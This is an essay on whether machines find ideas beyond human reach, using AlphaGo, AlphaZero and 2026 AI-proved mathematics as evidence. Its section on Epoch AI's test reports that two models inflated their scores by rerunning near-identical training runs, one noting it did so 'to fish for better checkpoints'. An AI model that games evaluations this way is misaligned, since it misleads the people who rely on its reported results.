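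People who use a tool need to follow its reasoning well enough to make their own decisions. Often they don't need to follow all of it. A computer can check a formal proof without anybody reading it, and a clinical trial can show that a drug works before anyone knows why. But without an independent test, people who can't follow the reasoning have to decide how far to trust the machine.

The fourth claim differs from the others because following an idea can be much easier than finding it. Anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 = 8,051 with a single multiplication. Someone given only 8,051 would need 23 divisions to find its factors by trying each prime in turn. With larger numbers the difference becomes enormous.

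For formal proofs, the fourth claim is true in principle. People could list every string of symbols, shortest first, and check each one until they found the proof. This is hopeless in practice, since an alphabet of 30 symbols gives about 10^1,477 strings of 1,000 symbols. Scientific explanations are harder still, because no mechanical procedure can tell a good one from a bad one.

Some ideas are easy to state but take a long time to find. Deutsch told Carroll that Darwin's theory fits into a paragraph, though he doubts that anyone but Darwin would have understood it from the paragraph alone. People had bred animals for thousands of years before anyone thought of natural selection. If a machine had produced the idea in 1800, biologists could have examined the evidence and decided for themselves whether to believe it. Such a machine could have been a tool, but it would have needed enough information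 about farming, fossils and populations to connect them with one idea.

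## Have machines produced ideas beyond the human ones they learned from?

Machines have many times found things in Go and in mathematics that their human sources had not already found, but it is much less clear whether they have found anything those sources could not have found. Some people say that a system trained on human work can only recombine it. Either kind of discovery would count against that claim if "recombine" is meant strictly. In a looser sense, the claim is too weak to test, because every English book, including Darwin's, recombines the same words, and every proof in Lean recombines the same few rules.

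### Three ways past imitation

A program that perfectly predicts a weak chess player's moves will play weak chess. To play better, it needs information that isn't in the examples or a better way of using the information that is.

Self-play and search can supply new information if the program can check its results against a goal. Consider a game in which two players take turns to remove one, two or three matches from a pile, and whoever takes the last match wins. A program that knows only the rules can reason as follows:

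- With one, two or three matches left, the player to move takes them all and wins.
- With four left, any move leaves one, two or three, so the player to move loses.
- With five, six or seven left, the player to move can leave four, and wins.
- With eight left, any move leaves five, six or seven, so the player to move loses.

The winning strategy is to leave a multiple of four. The program needed no example games, because the strategy follows from the rules. Chess and Go have far too many positions to work out a winning strategy this way, so programs learn from the results of their own games to estimate which positions are good.

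A program can also average out the errors of many people. If 101 doctors answer a yes-or-no question, and each has an independent 60% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. A model that learns from all the doctors and gives their most common answer can therefore be more accurate than any of them. This method fails if the doctors share a misconception. It also can't produce an answer that no doctor gave, so it improves judgement more than it produces new ideas.

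Finally, developers can train a model on its own successful attempts. The model first learns from human proofs, then tries problems it hasn't seen solved, and Lean rejects the failures. If one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, 100,000 attempts produce about 100 correct proofs, some of which may contain steps that no human proof did. After training on those, the model may succeed once in 50 attempts and be ready for harder problems. AlphaProof trained roughly this way. Human work matters most at the start, because a model that succeeded only once in a trillion attempts would have almost nothing to learn from.

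### Move 37

In March 2016, AlphaGo played five games against Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world. On move 37 of the second game, it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, where professionals rarely played so early. Some commentators thought the move was a mistake. AlphaGo won that game and won the match four games to one.

There is unusually direct evidence that AlphaGo was not imitating anyone when it played this move. Its network for predicting human moves estimated the chance that a human would play it at about 1 in 10,000. AlphaGo played it anyway because its search, guided by what it had learned from self-play, rated the resulting positions highly.

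People can break with habit too. Lee won the fourth game with a move that AlphaGo had rated about as unlikely as move 37. Professionals could see the point of move 37 once they had watched the rest of the game, so the idea was new but well within human understanding.

### Teaching grandmasters a machine's concepts

AlphaGo's successor AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. It is therefore a good test of whether people can learn ideas that a machine found on its own, but it isn't evidence of what a system trained on human work can do.

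Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, searched AlphaZero's network for chess ideas beyond human ones. They treated a concept as a pattern of activity inside the network, and looked for patterns that distinguished the lines of play AlphaZero chose from those it rejected. They dropped patterns that human games already accounted for, and patterns that didn't help another network learn to choose the same moves. For each remaining concept, they picked the positions that showed it most clearly.

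Four top grandmasters tried to solve some of these positions, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new positions that used the same concepts. All four did better on the new positions. Schut and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero may have knowledge that people lacked, but that this knowledge is "ultimately not beyond human grasp".

Four players is a very small sample, and practice alone may explain some of the improvement. The researchers also kept only the concepts that another network could learn, so they may have discarded important ideas that were hard to teach along with meaningless patterns. We can't tell from the study which were which.

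### A conjecture about quantum computers

Mathematics is a harder test because a proof usually needs an argument as well as a good move. Fortnow (2026) reports in *Open No More* that on October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that solved 372 major open problems. He adds that the AI solved fewer than 10% of the problems it received, so OpenAI must have given it more than 3,700. Other results followed in November, including a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture.

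Quantum computers can be far faster than ordinary ones when the input has a hidden pattern. In 2009 Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis asked whether they could also answer yes-or-no questions about random strings of bits with exponentially fewer reads of the input. They have no such advantage if an ordinary computer can predict how likely the quantum computer is to answer "yes" by reading only a few of the bits.

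PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) gives a small example, in which each x is a bit and the formula gives the probability of "yes":

f = 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃

Changing x₄ always changes the answer by 0.5. Changing x₃ changes it by only 0.1, and changing x₁ matters only when x₂ is 1. The computer should therefore read x₄ first. If x₄ is 1, the answer must be between 0.6 and 0.9, and the computer can then read the next most influential bit.

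This strategy would fail if a million bits each had a tiny influence, because no single bit would be worth reading. Aaronson and Ambainis conjectured that, for the formulas that matter here, at least one bit must have a substantial influence, however many bits there are, if the formula's value varies a good deal and each of its terms multiplies only a few bits together.

The startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) ran a non-public Anthropic model inside its own research system and had a complete proof on the third day. People had supplied the conjecture and its connection to quantum computing. PSI says the proof also builds on ideas from the mathematicians Shachar Lovett, Jiapeng Zhang and David Reimer, among others.

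Guy Blanc, Jordan Docter, Carmen Strassle and Li-Yang Tan had proved a special case in August. They read the full proof and have since written their own exposition of it. They told PSI that it "draws on and extends several lines of work", combining them "in a rather magical way". Aaronson says in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that he has not yet understood the proof of his own conjecture, but he thinks people would very likely have found one given some more years. The proof is probably best described as an original combination of human ideas that specialists could follow within weeks.

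### Connecting a network cheaply

Suppose a company has to connect several towns by cable and knows the price of every possible link. The cheapest set of links that connects them all is called a minimum spanning tree. The company can find it by going through the links from cheapest to most expensive and adding each one unless its two towns are already connected. If the links are AB for 1, BC for 2, AC for 3 and CD for 4, the company builds AB and BC, skips AC, and builds CD, for a total of 7.

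A perfect algorithm's running time would grow only in proportion to the number of links. Sorting the links by price takes longer than that. Researchers achieved the perfect running time in the 1990s with a method that relies on chance. It solves the problem for a random half of the links, then uses the answer to rule out most of the others. The best method that didn't rely on chance was very slightly slower, because its running time included an extra factor. That factor grows without limit, but so slowly that it would stay below five for any network anyone could build.

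Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song solved an open problem in *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (2026). They write that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", using OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, with "minimal human intellectual intervention". They verified the AI's work, then simplified and clarified it. According to Aaronson's *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), the problem had been open for decades, and the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had spent about two years on it.

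This is good evidence about where the ideas came from, because researchers normally have reason to claim good ideas as their own. "Minimal" leaves room for some human steering, but probably not much. People could also follow the idea even though they had not yet found it themselves, since three of them understood the algorithm well enough to simplify it for publication.

### A faster Fourier transform

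The Fourier transform converts a signal, such as a sound, into the frequencies that make it up. Phones and MRI scanners use it. Calculating it directly takes about N² operations for N samples. The fast Fourier transform, which James Cooley and John Tukey published in 1965, takes about N log N. For a million samples, that reduces a trillion operations to about 20 million.

In November 2026, OpenAI proved that the minimum number of operations for N samples is about N times the square root of log N, in the standard model that counts each weighted sum of two numbers as one operation. For a million samples, this would be about 4.5 million operations, multiplied by an unknown constant that may be large.

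Maier (2026), in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*, explains that the faster method starts from the Walsh–Hadamard transform, a simpler relative of the Fourier transform that uses only addition and subtraction. This transform replaces a pair of numbers such as 5 and 3 with their sum and difference, 8 and 2. For a longer list it repeats this with different pairings, so about a million numbers need 20 rounds. The new method processes many lists together, with their plus and minus signs shifted in a particular way. A fairly simple formula, whose complexity grows only with the square root of the number of rounds, then gives the exact result in almost every position. The method can predict where the formula fails and correct those positions separately.

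Coin tosses give a rough idea of why a square root might be enough. In 100 tosses, the number of heads is between 35 and 65 more than 99% of the time. A formula that has to work only for those 31 numbers can be simpler than one that has to work for all 101. The likely range grows only with the square root of the number of tosses.

OpenAI also had to prove that no method could do better, including methods nobody has thought of. The proof shows that if a method used too few operations, the Fourier transform would need to have a mathematical form that it can't have. Earlier proofs of this kind all needed extra restrictions, such as a limit on the size of the numbers the method could use.

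The result followed a series of smaller improvements. In 2023, Josh Alman and Kevin Rao slightly reduced the computation needed for the Walsh–Hadamard transform, and OpenAI's October manuscripts very slightly reduced it for the Fourier transform. Maier notes that the November paper also credits constructions by online contributors.

People understood this result much less well than the other two. A blogger rebuilt the Lean proof in about four hours, and it passed, but as of December 1 no specialist had published a review of the mathematics. So although anyone could be confident that the answer was right, very few people, if any, could have explained in detail why.

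### A reader who knew the field

Computers use Fourier transforms to multiply very large numbers. One of OpenAI's October manuscripts gave a method for multiplying n-bit numbers in slightly fewer than n log n steps. The previous record, published by David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven in 2021, was n log n, which most experts believed was the best possible.

Harvey (2026), in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm*, writes that the new work builds directly on an earlier algorithm he co-developed, and credits the model behind it with "brilliant ideas". After two weeks of very hard work, he had understood only a small fraction of the argument, so he gave up on reading the paper and asked Claude Fable 5.1 to explain it. Claude seemed to take in the whole paper within minutes and could answer detailed questions about it. Harvey suggests that people may have to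 ask such models to explain this kind of work in terms a human can follow.

By December 7 the programmer Vitalik Buterin had explained the algorithm step by step in *What AI math is like*, a post on his blog (vitalik.eth, 2026). Much of the algorithm uses established methods for splitting a Fourier transform into smaller pieces. The newer part handles large batches of Walsh–Hadamard transforms. It starts one block of numbers a step ahead of another, then uses additions and subtractions to swap them, so that each can skip a step. In the simplest version, making the two blocks compatible takes as much work as skipping the steps saves. The full algorithm saves slightly more work than it adds, but only with huge batches, so it has no practical use.

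Harvey's case also counts against a subtler version of the claim about recombination. A model that only reproduced experts' opinions would have treated n log n as the limit and not looked for anything faster.

### New ideas or known methods?

Mathematicians have given different answers for different results. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved a conjecture that Leslie Valiant had made in the 1970s, about a formula called the permanent. It says that no short series of additions and multiplications can calculate the permanent of a large table of numbers. Aaronson says that both proofs seem to begin with a "highly nontrivial" way of compressing calculations and end with diagonalisation, which he calls "the oldest trick in the book". (Diagonalisation constructs something that differs from every item on a list, and Georg Cantor used it in 1891 to show that some infinities are larger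 than others.)

OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many problems, is at the other extreme. The proof uses a code, which is a way of writing down information so that a few spot checks reveal any errors. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes text messages that his wife, Moshkovitz, sent on the night the proof was released. She had worked towards a proof for many years, and she described the code as "completely new" and "some alien craziness", unlike the codes that researchers in the field normally use.

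This is probably the best evidence of an idea that was new in kind, but it was her first impression of a paper she found horribly written. She thought a proof using a more natural code might still exist. If so, the strangeness is specific to the model's proof, and people could eventually prove the same theorem in a more familiar way.

Some other strange results quickly became familiar. In late October OpenAI disproved the exponential time hypothesis, which says roughly that the time needed to solve a certain type of logic puzzle grows exponentially with the puzzle's size. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali each posted a simpler proof within days. Both accepted a somewhat slower algorithm to make the idea easier to understand.

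The proof of the Riemann hypothesis may take longer. *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic who worked on the proof with Claude, released it as 17 million lines of Lean with a four-page announcement. Reading one line per second without sleeping would take 197 days. But the length of a formal proof is a poor guide to how hard its ideas are, because Lean requires every trivial step. A good exposition might be a tiny fraction of that length.

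### Where the machines fell short

Machines have done less well in AI research itself. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked models to invent a new way of training language models. Epoch AI compared their inventions with a recent human one, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had not seen that method. Each had 3,000 hours of computing time on a specialised chip and no internet access.

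Sol's method at first appeared to achieve 35% of the human method's gain. But it made training much slower, and some of the improvement came from repeated runs. After adjusting for both, Epoch AI put the figure at 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models also made their results look better than they were by repeating nearly identical training runs. If a useless method's scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will average about 1.5 points above the true level. Fable 5 wrote in its notes that its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints".

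A lack of ideas can't be the whole explanation, because newer models that had probably seen the human paper in training still failed to match its result. The test also covers only one invention, and neither Sol nor Fable 5 was among the strongest models by the time of the November proofs. Still, the test is a useful contrast with mathematics. Lean can reject a wrong proof with certainty and little compute, whereas a training experiment takes a lot of compute and its result depends partly on luck. A model that learns from its own verified attempts will improve much more slowly if verification is slow and unreliable.

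Even in mathematics, people chose the questions that the machines answered. Harvey thinks an automated system can now do mathematical research, or "at least the part that involves 'solving hard problems'", far better than any person. A conjecture such as the one Aaronson and Ambainis posed can guide other researchers for years before anyone proves it. The record of autumn 2026 contains much less evidence that machines can pose such fruitful questions than that they can answer them.

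### Ideas that people might never grasp

None of these results is a known example of cognitive closure. The grandmasters learned AlphaZero's concepts, and specialists understood the Aaronson–Ambainis proof. Harvey was slowly making progress. People had had only weeks to study most of the proofs that nobody had understood by early December.

The evidence is also selective. People tend to notice a machine's idea when it answers a question they asked, in a form that they or Lean can check. An idea that helped with a question nobody had thought of might look like noise. Similarly, a pattern that Schut and colleagues discarded might have been a concept too hard to teach.

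A better test would take much longer. Suppose that in 20 years many able mathematicians have studied the code in the Unique Games proof, with models available to explain it in whatever way they ask. If the mathematicians can check every step but still can't predict when a similar code would work, while the models reliably can, that would be the first good evidence of an idea beyond human reach. We still wouldn't know whether people lacked the concept or only the working memory to use it.
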